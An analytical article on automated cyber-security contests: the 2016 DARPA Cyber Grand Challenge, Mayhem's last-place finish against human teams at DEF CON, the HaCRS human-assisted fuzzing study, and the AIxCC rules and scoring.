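Mechanical Phish exploited more programs and captured more flags than any other machine, and rivals exploited fewer of its programs than of any other machine's. It still scored less than an idle team would have. Its 402 flags were worth at most 13,400 points, and Shellphish estimates that the machine lost about 17,000 points because of the rounds it spent offline while patching.

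When Shellphish set its early-patching policy, it assumed that rivals would exploit about 70% of the programs, but the true figure was 24%. After the contest, the team recalculated its score under different policies.

| Policy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly everything early (what happened) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Attack first, and patch a program only afterwards | 271,506 | 1st |
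| Neither attack nor patch | 255,678 | 3rd |

The third policy is for a machine to patch its own copy of a program as soon as it has attacked that program, on the assumption that a rival can copy an exploit after seeing it used. With this policy, Mechanical Phish would have finished 1,464 points ahead of Mayhem, and the students would have earned another $1.25 million.

Shellphish calls these calculations fantasy, and they favour the team that made them. Shellphish changed its own machine's policy with full knowledge of the results and left the other six machines as they were, including Mayhem with its breakdown. The simulated winning margin is only about half a percent, and the scoring was not that precise. When a program first appeared and nobody could yet have patched it, every team should have received the same availability score, but the averages ranged from 0.982 for Shellphish to 0.999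 for CSDS. Shellphish reckons that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams could have changed the order of second to sixth place, but not the winner. Since this error worked against Shellphish, its simulated margin might have been larger with fairer measurements.

A machine that patched every program quickly and without failures could have finished several thousand points ahead of fuzyll's idle team, even allowing for exploits that landed before any patch could go live. It would have lost at most 16,400 points for taking each of the 82 programs offline for one round, while the idle team lost 25,900 to successful exploits. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 programs but had to withdraw 17, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In tests before the final, fewer than 2% had failed. A timing bug also made the machine submit some patches repeatedly,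 and each submission meant another round offline.

Mechanical Phish's worst moment came after round 39, when it patched one program and the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped. It checked each program separately and had a rule for withdrawing slow patches, so it withdrew them all, undoing hours of work in a few minutes. In the next three rounds it scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 points, while an idle team would have scored 2,900 each time. The mistake lost it about 4,900 points, more than the gap between third and fourth place. Price and colleagues describe a similar case in which one program used so much processor time that it slowed the others on the same computer. A person might have wondered why everything had slowed at once and removed only the newest patch.

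Other faults were equally simple. The machine tried to download all the recorded network traffic every minute, was soon overwhelmed, and analysed none of it after the first 15 rounds. A stray line of code stopped it from producing exploits for any entry made up of several programs. Partly for this reason, it produced exploits for only 15 of the more than 40 programs in which it found promising crashes. An engineer could probably have fixed either fault during the contest if the rules had allowed it.

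The best policy would have been to patch a program as soon as someone exploited it, but that required detecting the exploit. Shellphish decided before the final that its machine couldn't do this reliably, because a crash did not always mean that an attack had worked, and replaying the recorded traffic often gave a different result. At least one rival did better. Price and colleagues describe a machine that generally waited for signs of a break-in before patching, and Shellphish suspected that Xandra worked this way.

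### Slammer, Heartbleed and Crackaddr

For the final, the organisers wrote small programs that recreated several famous flaws from real software. Attacks on these programs come closest to a direct measurement of speed, because the public archive records when each one succeeded or failed.

One program imitated the Microsoft database service that the SQL Slammer worm attacked in January 2003. The worm spread around the world in about ten minutes. Cromulence, the company that wrote the program, describes the flaw in *CROMU 00094*, the program's file in the archive, as a straightforward overflow and rates it easy to find, prove and patch. A message triggers the overflow if it begins with the right command and is too long for a 64-byte space.

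Xandra successfully attacked all six rivals with it in round 3. Exploits went live one round after a machine submitted them, so Xandra must have had this one by the end of round 2, no more than about 17 minutes into the game. By round 6, which began roughly 35 minutes after the start, five other machines had working exploits and six of the seven had defences that stopped the attacks. The seventh, Jima, never produced a working exploit for the flaw, and rivals were still breaking into its copy in round 26.

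The Heartbleed program was harder to attack. An attacker first had to complete part of a handshake, the opening exchange of an encrypted connection, and then arrange the program's memory so that an overlong reply would contain secret data. Cromulence's *CROMU 00097* rates the flaw easy to find and patch but of medium difficulty to prove. Three machines had defences by round 2, and six by round 4, about 23 minutes into the game. Only Mayhem exploited the flaw, from round 3 onwards, and only against Crspy, the one machine that had not defended itself.

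These logs confirm Dark Reading's report at the time that, within minutes, six machines patched each flaw, six proved that Slammer could be exploited, and one proved the same of Heartbleed. One of the event's commentators told the publication that such work had previously taken people days and weeks. The machines were impressively fast at writing exploits and patches for small programs.

It is less clear that such machines would have prevented the original incidents. Microsoft had released a patch for the Slammer flaw months before the worm appeared, but most affected systems had not installed it, so writing the patch faster would not have helped them. Heartbleed did go undiscovered for more than two years, but the machines in the final had an easier search. Every program they received was known to contain a flaw, and they had only about 15 to examine at a time. Nobody had told security researchers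 to look at the flawed function in OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. Automation also played a part in the real discovery, since Cromulence notes that a commercial testing tool detected the flaw.

The Heartbleed results also show that a machine could defend a program without proving what was wrong with it. Five of the six machines that blocked the attack never produced a working exploit. Mechanical Phish's general protections, for example, did not depend on finding this flaw. Some of the others may have found it but failed to arrange the memory correctly for an exploit, though the attack log does not show whether they did.

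A third reconstruction, based on the Crackaddr flaw in the email program Sendmail, was much harder. According to Communications of the ACM, a commentator called it "the Everest of program analysis", and DARPA's Mike Walker considered its proof the most notable result of the day. Crackaddr is better evidence than Slammer that the machines could do more than find simple overflows quickly, though it was just one of 82 programs.

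### How many flaws the machines really fixed

According to Firstpost, Walker said the machines had identified 650 vulnerabilities and rewritten 421 programs to fix them, but both numbers are misleading.

The figure of 650 probably counts the same flaws several times, perhaps once for each machine or each crash, since 650 different flaws would mean about eight in each of the 82 programs. The number that anyone can check is much smaller. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017), Chris Eagle, who helped to design the scoring, said that the machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 programs. Most of these vulnerabilities were overflows of the same general kind as the one in the cloakroom example.

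*DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* (Kerner, 2016) makes clear that the 421 is a count of replacement programs. A replacement might fix a flaw, harden a program that nobody attacked, or break the program. Mechanical Phish submitted 107 replacements and Galactica 108, together about half the total. Some of Mechanical Phish's were accidental repeats.

Many of the patches also added general protections instead of correcting individual flaws. Price and colleagues had hoped that penalties for slow programs would discourage this. But the contest programs were so small that almost any change would have slowed them by a large percentage, so the organisers padded each one with an unnecessary document and a calculation on it. Teams discovered that they could delete the padding and use the time saved for general protections.

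According to Eagle's summary, the machines found unintended flaws in at least five of the 20 programs. These were genuine discoveries, if small ones. But Eagle counted only one legitimate exploit that corrupted the heap, the area of memory from which a program takes extra space as it runs. Heap flaws are common in real software, and exploiting them often means arranging memory in several careful steps. This was harder than usual in the contest because its programs managed their heaps in ways that were new to the machines.

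### DARPA's verdict

On the evening of the final, Walker said the contest had given "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". DARPA also quoted a comparison with the Wright brothers' first flight, which did not go very far. The programme had cost about $55 million over three years.

The claim is fair as a proof of principle. Machines found flaws, wrote exploits and installed patches for nine hours with no human help, and in the easier cases they did it in minutes. No earlier contest had shown this. In a speech reported by the U.S. Department of Defense, Walker also acknowledged that the machines used huge computing power on small programs, and that the bugs they found were less complex than those in real software.

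Walker went further at the press conference. Kerner quotes him as saying that machines could detect attacks on unknown flaws "in use and respond immediately". That claim is much harder to support. Mechanical Phish patched early because it could not reliably detect attacks. Price and colleagues describe another machine that patched half its programs whether or not anyone had attacked them. Even the machine that usually waited for a break-in before patching could not recover from a bad patch, because its builders had removed the code for this at the last minute.

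The final ranking is weak evidence about which machine had the best technology. In *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), part of the same mailing-list discussion, the security researcher Dave Aitel asked whether Mayhem could find any bugs that the freely available systems could not, or whether the final score was "essentially noise" on that point. Shellphish's figures on measurement error suggest that noise accounts for much of the ranking from second to sixth place. Mayhem's early lead was too large to be noise, and it exploited more programs than any other machine while it was running. But Mechanical Phish exploited more over the full day, and a bad estimate and some faulty patches left it with a lower score than it would have earned by doing nothing.

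DARPA released the machines' patches and the exploits written by the programs' authors, so researchers can test how many of the patches on the 62 unexploited programs would have worked. But they cannot reproduce the final exactly. Stortz pointed out eight months later that DARPA had not published the scoring code or the version of the operating system kernel used in the final.

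## Mayhem against fourteen human teams at DEF CON

DEF CON, which was under way in Las Vegas at the same time, has its own attack-and-defence contest. On the morning of 5 August 2016, the day after the machine final, the contest's organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, invited Mayhem to play against fourteen human teams, and ForAllSecure accepted. Play began that day and ended on 7 August. Mayhem came last, according to the organisers' *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016).

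| Place | Team | Score | Points ahead of Mayhem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 | 41,508 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 | 26,844 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 | 25,421 |
| 4 | HITCON | 93,539 | 21,492 |
| 5 | KaisHack GoN | 91,331 | 19,284 |
| 6 | LC↯BC | 84,412 | 12,365 |
| 7 | Eat Sleep Pwn Repeat | 80,859 | 8,812 |
| 8 | binja | 80,812 | 8,765 |
| 9 | pasten | 78,518 | 6,471 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 | 5,997 |
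| 11 | 9447 | 77,722 | 5,675 |
| 12 | Dragon Sector | 75,320 | 3,273 |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 | 1,946 |
| 14 | 侍 ("samurai") | 73,368 | 1,321 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 | – |

Mayhem scored 1,321 points fewer than the fourteenth-place team, a gap of less than 2%, and 37% fewer than the winner, Carnegie Mellon University's Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP). PPP's lead over second place was larger than the gap between sixth place and Mayhem.

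Mike Walker of DARPA said in the agency's announcement that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking", because the other players were masters on their home turf. Mayhem did finish last, but the gap was so small that fourteenth place would hardly have been surprising. The DEF CON organisers were confident that, in the longer term, technology from the Cyber Grand Challenge would become a fixture of hacking contests.

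### Why the scores changed afterwards

These are corrected scores. Teams were supposed to upload an exploit once, and the scoring system was supposed to rerun it in every later round. The system did not do this during the contest, although the organisers had told some teams that it would. Legitimate Business Syndicate therefore reran the game after the convention and published the new scores.

The correction was fair to teams that had relied on what they were told, but it could not change how anyone had played. A team that was hit by an attack once and did not see it again had little reason to hurry with a patch. In the second run, the same attack could succeed round after round against a program the team might otherwise have fixed. Mayhem was only 1,321 points from fourteenth place, so an effect like this could have decided who came last.

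Vamosi gives different scores in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, an episode of ForAllSecure's own podcast. He puts PPP at 133,000 points and Mayhem at 73,000, with the next team only 300 ahead, but the episode cites no source. The 133,000 could be a slip for 113,000, and 73,000 plus 300 is close to the fourteenth team's 73,368. The numbers might instead be half-remembered scores from before the correction. The episode is unreliable on other details too, since one player recalls Mayhem facing sixteen human teams rather than fourteen. The organisers' table is the better source, and Brumley used it in his 2018 article about Mayhem.

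### A human game rebuilt for a machine

In a normal DEF CON final, each team has a privileged account on a server. Players can replace programs, shut down suspicious processes and send attacks straight to a rival's address. For 2016 the organisers dropped all of this and adopted the format of the machine final. Every program ran on DECREE, DARPA's simplified operating system. Teams uploaded their patches and exploits to a central scoring system, which ran them. The organisers kept the interface the machines had used and added a friendlier version for people.

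The organisers described the pace of the game with an invented example. One team uploads an exploit in round 16, and the scoring system starts running it in round 17. The victim studies its recorded traffic, works out what is happening and uploads a patch in round 20. In round 21 the patched program is deliberately kept offline and fails every check, while the other teams can already download the patch and examine it. When the program returns in round 22, the victim has lost four rounds to the attack and one to its own patch.

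A machine that detected the first attack and had a patch ready before the end of round 17 would have lost only two rounds. The format therefore rewarded quick reactions, which should have suited Mayhem.

It also kept human players from relying on habits they had built up over years. Eyre, a PPP member who had not worked on Mayhem, told Vamosi that the game was very different from earlier ones and that the team had to learn DECREE and write new tools for it. But the organisers had announced a year earlier that the winning machine would take part, and they put DECREE problems into two successive qualifying rounds. They also pointed teams to a simulator of the scoring interface, although it stored uploads without running them.

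PPP was the best-prepared team. It had solved every problem in the May qualifying round with almost six hours to spare. Eyre said the team had written tools to automate some of the analysis and had its own small fuzzing system, similar to Mayhem but less extensive. At least two of its members, whom the podcast calls Tyler and Ned, had also worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge. Tyler, PPP's captain, had spent two years on it and went from one contest to the other overnight. Brumley was both head of ForAllSecure and PPP's faculty mentor. Some of the same people were therefore behind both Mayhem and the team that beat it most heavily. This may partly explain PPP's big lead, since probably no other human team knew the format so well.

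The contest compared a machine with people who had good, though fairly modest, tools, which is the right comparison. Every patch in the game was public, and a team had to track which version each rival was running to choose the right exploit. With fifteen teams and about a dozen programs, a team could have up to 180 versions to follow if all the programs were in play at once. Eyre thought this was a job for automated analysis. Ned was sure that players could automate far more of the game, but said that hobby teams had no reason to put in that much work. Mayhem's developers had DARPA's money as an incentive.

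### Why Mayhem came last

Tyler attributes part of the result to differences in the programs. DARPA's final had 82, ranging from easy to slightly hard. DEF CON had about a dozen at most, and Tyler remembers them all as very hard.

This removed much of the benefit of working at scale. In the machine final, new programs kept arriving, and a machine could do well by quickly exploiting the few that suited it. Mayhem won after exploiting only 11 of the 82. At DEF CON, a machine had few other programs to try if one didn't suit it, while a human team could put several people on each program for hours.

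Brumley's cost figures show the same difference, though he uses them to argue for automation. When Brumley and colleagues ran Mayhem on the programs in Debian, its exploits cost about $21 each in computing. DEFKOR's best-known player, Loki, had earned $145,000 earlier in 2016 for three exploits against Chrome, Edge and Safari, or about $48,000 each. But Mayhem could take its 250 exploits from anywhere in Debian, whereas Loki had to break into three particular programs that their makers had spent heavily to protect, a task closer to the problems at DEF CON.

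Hard programs may also require an attacker to combine several flaws. Ned gives the example of ordinary software, which often places data at random addresses in memory. An attacker who wants to overwrite an address first needs a different flaw that reveals where data is stored. Someone has to tell the machine that the leaked value is useful and how to use it. According to Ned, a machine would need people to keep it up to date because methods of exploiting flaws changed every year, though methods of finding them had changed little in a decade.

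Faults in the connection between Mayhem and the game also hurt Mayhem's performance. DARPA's team did not share its scoring system because it worried that a weakness in the system might leak out. The DEF CON organisers had to write their own, which was supposed to behave the same way from the outside. Tyler says they had no real chance to test it with Mayhem. Ned remembers small misconfigurations that interfered with Mayhem's attempts to exploit programs.

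The best-documented fault was in the network records. Each team received a copy of the traffic reaching its own programs, including its rivals' attacks, and could extract exploits from it to use against others. Alex Rebert, who led the Mayhem team, told Vamosi that many exploits in these contests come from studying what other teams send. At DEF CON the records swapped sender and receiver, so if PPP attacked Mayhem, the record showed Mayhem attacking PPP.

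PPP's players saw that the labels were wrong and swapped them in their heads. Mayhem had no code for checking the records it received, so it could not interpret them. Rebert spent much of one night changing Mayhem's software so that it could analyse all the traffic. Mayhem then found a few more crashes, which Rebert considered significant.

It is unclear how many points Mayhem lost to these faults. If the organisers kept DARPA's scoring formula, an exploit that worked against all fourteen rivals could add up to 200 points per round. Seven such rounds would have lifted Mayhem to fourteenth place, so the faults could easily explain why it came last instead of a place or two higher. Catching PPP would have taken more than 200 such rounds, counting each program separately. The swapped records seem unlikely to explain that gap, especially as Mayhem had the repaired software for at least the last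 day. But if the misconfigurations also stopped Mayhem from using exploits it had already found, it could have lost many more points. Ned thinks the contest never clearly showed how Mayhem would have done on equal terms.

Rebert thinks that machines are "not very flexible" and that the night's work showed the value of having people involved, and does not treat the faults as mere bad luck. Rebert, Tyler and Ned had all worked on the machine side, which might incline them to blame the connection, but Tyler and Ned had also just won with the human team. Incorrect labels and badly documented interfaces are also common outside contests, so a system that fails because of them has a real weakness, even if a programmer can fix it in a night.

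The repair also means that Mayhem was not fully autonomous, although Legitimate Business Syndicate called it the first autonomous computer system to play in the contest. According to Tyler, the organisers had relaxed the rules a little to let some people work on the Mayhem team. For most of the contest, these people only made sure that it kept running. Rebert's change did not give Mayhem the location of any flaw, but it led to new crashes during play, and nobody could have made such a change in DARPA's final. Mayhem therefore had some engineering help in earning its last-place score.

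### What Mayhem did better than people

One flaw at DEF CON let an attacker write a single zero byte just outside the intended area of memory. PPP's players could use it to crash the program, but to score they would have had to gain control of two of the processor's registers, which looked like too much trouble with only one misplaced zero.

Tyler describes how Mayhem exploited this in several stages. The zero replaced the lowest byte of a stored address. When the program later used that address to restore some saved values, it restored the wrong ones from the wrong location. This corrupted the program's variables, which let Mayhem attack it again in a different way and gain the control it needed.

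Eyre tells what seems to be the same story. George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, was playing for PPP and had found a flaw that he complained looked annoying to exploit. While he was still working on it, PPP saw Mayhem exploiting the same flaw against them. Tyler, though, remembers learning about Mayhem's exploit only afterwards. Brumley also recounts such a case, and says Mayhem took a fraction of a second to work through a program state too complicated for people to follow.

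One exploit is limited evidence, particularly when everyone describing it had some connection with Mayhem or PPP, but it does illustrate a kind of task on which a machine can beat experts. Hotz and his teammates understood the flaw but doubted that it was worth the hours of tedious bookkeeping needed to exploit it, which was a sensible judgement on a busy weekend. Mayhem could do that bookkeeping quickly. Its speed therefore changed which flaws were worth pursuing, as well as how soon an exploit was ready.

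Mayhem's patches were good enough for rivals to use. All patches were public, so a team could save work by installing another team's. This was risky with a human team's patch, which might contain a back door that only its makers could use. Mechanical Phish had put such back doors in its patches, as Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain in *Mechanical Phish*. ForAllSecure had considered doing the same with Mayhem but decided against it, fearing it would go wrong. Tyler knew this, so PPP sometimes used Mayhem's patch when it looked good. Other teams did too, some of them apparently because they had seen their rivals choose it.

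Because teams could copy each other's patches, Mayhem's defensive work earned points for its opponents too. A fast patch helped Mayhem only until others downloaded it, which they could do in the same round that Mayhem's own program was offline. Mayhem's score probably understates how useful its patches were, though there is no count of how often teams copied them.

Brumley writes that Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days, and Rebert remembers it being second or third from last for much of the contest. Both were probably recalling the live scores, which the second run later changed. Walker had wanted to watch the opening minutes, when he thought automation could have an advantage, but neither Brumley nor Rebert mentions how Mayhem did then.

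### The missing do-nothing score

Mayhem scored 72,047 points, 63% of PPP's total. That percentage may overstate how well Mayhem did against PPP, because a team that never acted would also have earned points for running working programs.

fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, calculated that doing nothing would have earned third place in the machine final. If the DEF CON organisers kept DARPA's formula, the attack bonus was even more thinly spread. With fourteen rivals instead of six, an exploit that worked against one of them added at most about 14 points a round, compared with 33 in the machine final. The victim still lost half its score for that program. Large differences in attacking skill could therefore produce fairly small differences in points.

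How good Mayhem's result was depends heavily on what an idle team would have scored. If an idle team would have scored 60,000, Mayhem gained about 12,000 points by playing and PPP gained about 53,600, more than four times as many. If an idle team would have scored 75,000, Mayhem would have scored higher by doing nothing. Both idle scores are hypothetical, but the final scores alone do not rule out either.

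An idle team would probably have done worse against the field at DEF CON than in the machine final. In the machine final, attacks seldom succeeded, so an idle team would have kept most of its defence points. Fourteen expert teams working on a dozen programs very likely broke into a larger share of them. Six teams at the bottom finished within 6,000 points of one another, which could mean that several gained little over a common minimum or that they were similar in ability.

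It should be possible to settle the question with the data from the final, which Legitimate Business Syndicate's *DEF CON Capture the Flag 2016* (2016) offers for download. The organisers had promised to include the complete state of both the original game and the corrected run, along with the source code of the programs and the game. Someone could use the data to repeat fuzyll's calculation. If the data include the exploits, running them all against the unpatched programs would be better, because it would also catch exploits that failed only because every rival had already patched. Nobody appears to have published either analysis, so it is still uncertain whether Mayhem's actions at DEF CON earned it any points on balance.

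### Shellphish and its machine

Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both finals, so its members could use Mechanical Phish to help them at DEF CON. They came tenth with 78,044 points, about 8% more than Mayhem.

As human players looked for flaws in a program, Mechanical Phish used their inputs as starting points for its own search. A player who understood what a program was for could get it into an unusual state within minutes, and the fuzzer then varied that player's input thousands of times. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, members of the team, report that this often took the search deep into a program and exposed flaws that Mechanical Phish could not have found alone. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine working from human input.

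Nobody knows where Shellphish's players would have finished without their machine, so their tenth place can't show that such mixed teams are not much of an advance. The machine might have lifted them from fourteenth, or they might have finished tenth anyway and the machine only saved them time on fuzzing. When Vamosi raised the possibility that mixed teams were not much of an advance, Rebert replied by asking how one could tell whether a mixed team did well because of its people or its system.

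The "more than half" figure also leaves Rebert's question unanswered, because it credits each flaw to whichever partner finished the job. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, the machine sometimes found a flaw before the people did, which suggests that the players would have found some of these flaws themselves a little later. In those cases the machine saved time, which matters in an attack-and-defence contest, but didn't increase the number of flaws found. The figure also counts vulnerabilities, not points, and one easy exploit that works early against every rival can score more points than several difficult ones that arrive late.

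### Small jobs for untrained people

The experience at DEF CON led members of Shellphish and their colleagues to run a more careful experiment, described in *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017). Their "human-assisted cyber reasoning system" (HaCRS), a modified Mechanical Phish, ran the analysis and gave people small jobs when it got stuck. Usually, people run the analysis and hand parts of it to their tools.

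For each job, a person used a program and tried to make it run code that no earlier input had reached. The person saw a short description of the program, records of previous sessions and a window for typing input. HaCRS also looked for messages that the program could print but had not yet printed, and offered these as targets. For a game of rock-paper-scissors, a target might be the message for winning. A person can try to win a game, whereas the symbolic execution tool can only work through a long series of branches, changing one at a time. HaCRS passed every useful input to its fuzzer and showed people inputs from the fuzzer as examples.

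Most of the helpers were ordinary internet users who didn't need to know anything about computing. The researchers recruited just over 300 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid about $2,000 for all their experiments. Five computer science students, who knew programming but not security analysis, also worked on a random sample of 23 programs.

From 250 Cyber Grand Challenge programs, the researchers chose the 85 that people could operate by typing readable text. They then tried to crash these programs with different combinations of people and automation.

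| Who or what searched | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained workers alone | 0 | 47% |
| Untrained workers and students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzing alone | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

Human help raised the number of crashed programs from 36 to 56, an increase of 55%. The fuzzer crashed 48 programs with help from untrained people, compared with 36 with help from symbolic execution. The same people crashed none by themselves, although they reached slightly more of the code than the fully automatic system. They mostly used the programs sensibly, which seldom causes a crash, and the fuzzer then introduced errors into their inputs.

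One program stored song lyrics and refused certain words. Enough near misses, such as misspellings of the forbidden words, would overflow its memory. The program checked words with a calculation that symbolic execution could not easily reverse, so the automatic tools produced gibberish and never triggered the check. But the program printed a depressing message when it started, which led the workers to type words that turned out to be on the list. The researchers then ran the fuzzer for an hour from the workers' inputs and it found the flaw, whereas it found nothing in an hour from the machine's own inputs.

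Another program took pizza orders and expected the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. Mechanical Phish had no built-in knowledge of this order, which nearly everyone knows. People reached 52% of the program's code, and the automatic tools reached 19%.

All 20 crashes that human help added came from the 75 programs that the researchers had classed as doing something a person could reason about, such as playing a game or keeping records. The other ten programs did things like compressing data. The researchers had already left out two-thirds of the original programs because people could not easily operate them, so the 55% improvement would probably be smaller across the whole collection.

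Shoshitaishvili and colleagues credit the improvement to non-experts, which is slightly too generous. The full system also included students, and one of them crashed the only program that people broke without a fuzzer. That program stored named values and failed if a name was blank. But the students had almost no effect on the typical amount of code reached, so most of the gain probably came from the non-experts. Everything cost $2,000 in total, so the non-experts' help cost at most about $100 per additional crash, not counting the researchers' time.

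Neither the HaCRS experiment nor Shellphish's tenth place at DEF CON shows how much a machine adds to a team of skilled hackers. Shellphish had skilled people and a machine, but the team did not also compete without the machine. HaCRS compared people working without a machine to people working with one, but the people were untrained, and it counted crashes instead of working exploits or points against live opponents. A direct test would give equally good expert teams the same programs and let only some of the teams use the machine.

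Even that test could not fully separate the people's contribution from the machine's. HaCRS crashed 56 programs, and it would have crashed 20 fewer without people and 55 fewer without its automatic tools. Those losses add up to 75, more than the total, because many of the crashes needed both a person's idea of what the program was for and a fuzzer's thousands of variations on it.

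## The AI Cyber Challenge: rules, scoring and the systems built for it

In DARPA's 2016 contest, machines analysed small compiled programs on DECREE, a simplified operating system. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) received the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the projects ranged from about 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. They studied the contest's database and the code of all seven finalists. About half of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the contest, and several others worked for the organisers.

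DARPA also built the contest around language models, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied. Teams no longer attacked each other. Each system worked alone on its own copy of the same projects, so AIxCC was more like a puzzle contest than an attack-and-defence contest. A team that did nothing would therefore have scored zero, whereas an idle team in 2016 might have come third.

Systems in AIxCC no longer had to write exploits that took control of a program or leaked its secret data, as they had in the 2016 final. An input that made the program fail was enough.

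The input went in through a harness, a small program that passes a file of raw data to one part of a project. A harness for the cloakroom program might read a ticket number and a name from the file and call the function that stores the name. The organisers took most of the harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. They also compiled the projects with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program as soon as it does something dangerous, such as writing past the end of its memory. In Java, which prevents most memory errors, the checks detect other problems, such as input that makes the program run a command the attacker chose.

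This covered many more kinds of flaw than in 2016, but a flaw still counted only if a harness could reach it and the program then visibly failed. People had also written the harnesses in advance, thereby deciding which parts of each project to test.

### From 42 entrants to seven

DARPA published draft rules for the semifinal in December 2023 and revised them in March 2024 after public comments, according to its *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024). Forty-two teams entered the semifinal, held at DEF CON in August 2024, and seven advanced to the final. Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company and one of the seven, reported that each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the next year.

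The semifinal had two design faults that the organisers corrected for the final. In the semifinal, a patch could score only if the same system had also submitted a proof of vulnerability for the flaw, which held back systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, a system could submit a patch without a proof, and the organisers tested the patch against every team's proofs as well as their own.

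The other fault was that every project in the semifinal came in its own format, so adapting a system to each one took a lot of engineering. The organisers switched to the standard OSS-Fuzz format and let teams run their own cloud computers instead of working inside a restricted environment.

Three unscored exhibition rounds preceded the scored one. Teams had 48 hours to examine a code change in the April 2025 round, eight hours in May and six in June. The practice exposed some ordinary bugs. In the second round, Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, crashed after three of 18 challenges because of a problem with filename length, according to the company's slides, *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025). When the engineers reran the round later, Buttercup succeeded on all 18.

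Team Atlanta found a potentially fatal bug in its system, Atlantis, only hours before the final deadline. Atlantis was supposed to leave harnesses unpatched, and it recognised them by the letters "fuzz" in the file path. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the practice projects, and Atlantis would have refused to patch anything in a project with such a name. No project in the scored round had "ossfuzz" in its name.

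### Four tasks and their points

The organisers modelled the tasks on the points in a software project when someone should check the code. In a full scan, which represented the release of a new version, the system searched the whole project. In a delta scan, which represented developers accepting a change, only flaws that the change had introduced or exposed counted. These could include flaws in old code, for example if a change to the settings switched on a part of the program that nobody could reach before.

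The third task was to judge a report from a static-analysis tool, which looks for suspicious code without running it. Such tools raise many false alarms, and five of the 13 reports in the final were wrong. The fourth task was to bundle findings, for example by linking a patch to the proof of the flaw it fixed, so that a maintainer doesn't have to match them up.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets the following values.

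| Submission | Points if sent at once | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Correct verdict on a static-analysis report | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle of a proof and its patch | 4 | 2 |
| Bundle of a proof, its patch and a matching report | 7 | 5 |

A bundle had no time penalty of its own, but its score included half the value of its proof and patch, so it lost points if they were submitted late. An incorrect link between its items made the bundle's value negative.

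A system earned 12 points for immediately proving, patching and bundling a flaw, but two for only proving it. The other ten points depended on a good patch, which gave teams a much stronger incentive to repair code than in 2016, when general hardening often did just as well.

A patch had to stop every crash that any team or the organisers had found for the flaw, and it had to pass the project's tests. The rules banned patches that merely hid a problem. The guide's example is a program that releases the same memory twice, which a system could "fix" by deleting every instruction that releases memory. People reviewed the patches after the round.

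Testing patches against every team's proofs brought back a little of the rivalry of 2016, because one team's proof could reveal that another's patch was incomplete. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that Buttercup deliberately submitted proofs that might break rivals' patches.

### What speed and accuracy were worth

A submission's value fell in a straight line from 100% at the start of a challenge to 50% at the deadline:

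value = full points × (0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time)).

The organisers then multiplied all the points a team had earned on that challenge by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were correct. The table shows both rules applied to one six-point patch.

| Correct submissions | Accuracy factor | Patch sent at once | Patch sent at the last minute |
|---|---|---|---|
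| 100% | 1 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 0.9999 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 0.9375 | 5.63 | 2.81 |
| 40% | 0.8704 | 5.22 | 2.61 |

Late submissions lowered a system's score far more than fairly frequent errors did. In a six-hour challenge, a perfectly accurate system that took just over an hour and a half to submit its patch would have scored the same as one that submitted immediately but was wrong 60% of the time.

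The first few wrong guesses barely lower a system's score. Suppose a system has earned 12 points for one flaw, with three correct submissions, and then submits two more patches without proofs. If both are wrong, its accuracy falls to 60% and it loses about 0.3 points. If one is right, it gains up to six points. On average, the two guesses can raise the score if each has even a 3% chance of being right. Theori, a security company whose finalist team was based in Austin, Texas, seems to have reasoned similarly. Trail of Bits gathered from an interview that Theori's system would send up to two speculative patches for every one it had confirmed with a proof.

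A patch that compiled but failed the project's tests did not lower a team's accuracy score, because developers routinely revise their work after a failed test. Resubmitting a valid proof didn't lower it either, but submitting a duplicate patch did, since a maintainer would have to read both patches.

In AIxCC, submitting a patch hours earlier raised its score, but a few minutes made little difference. In a six-hour challenge, submitting ten minutes earlier added less than 0.1 points. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final, rounds lasted under six minutes, and a single successful attack halved the victim's score for that program in that round. A faster rival in AIxCC also took no points away from a slower team, so a skilled person who needed an afternoon for a patch could still have earned at least half its value. The volume would have been harder for people to handle, because up to eight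 projects could be open at once.

### The budget for 143 hours

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody could intervene in the systems. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, or roughly $940 an hour in total. Submissions made after a team had exhausted either budget did not count. Teams gained nothing by leaving money unspent, but none used up either budget.

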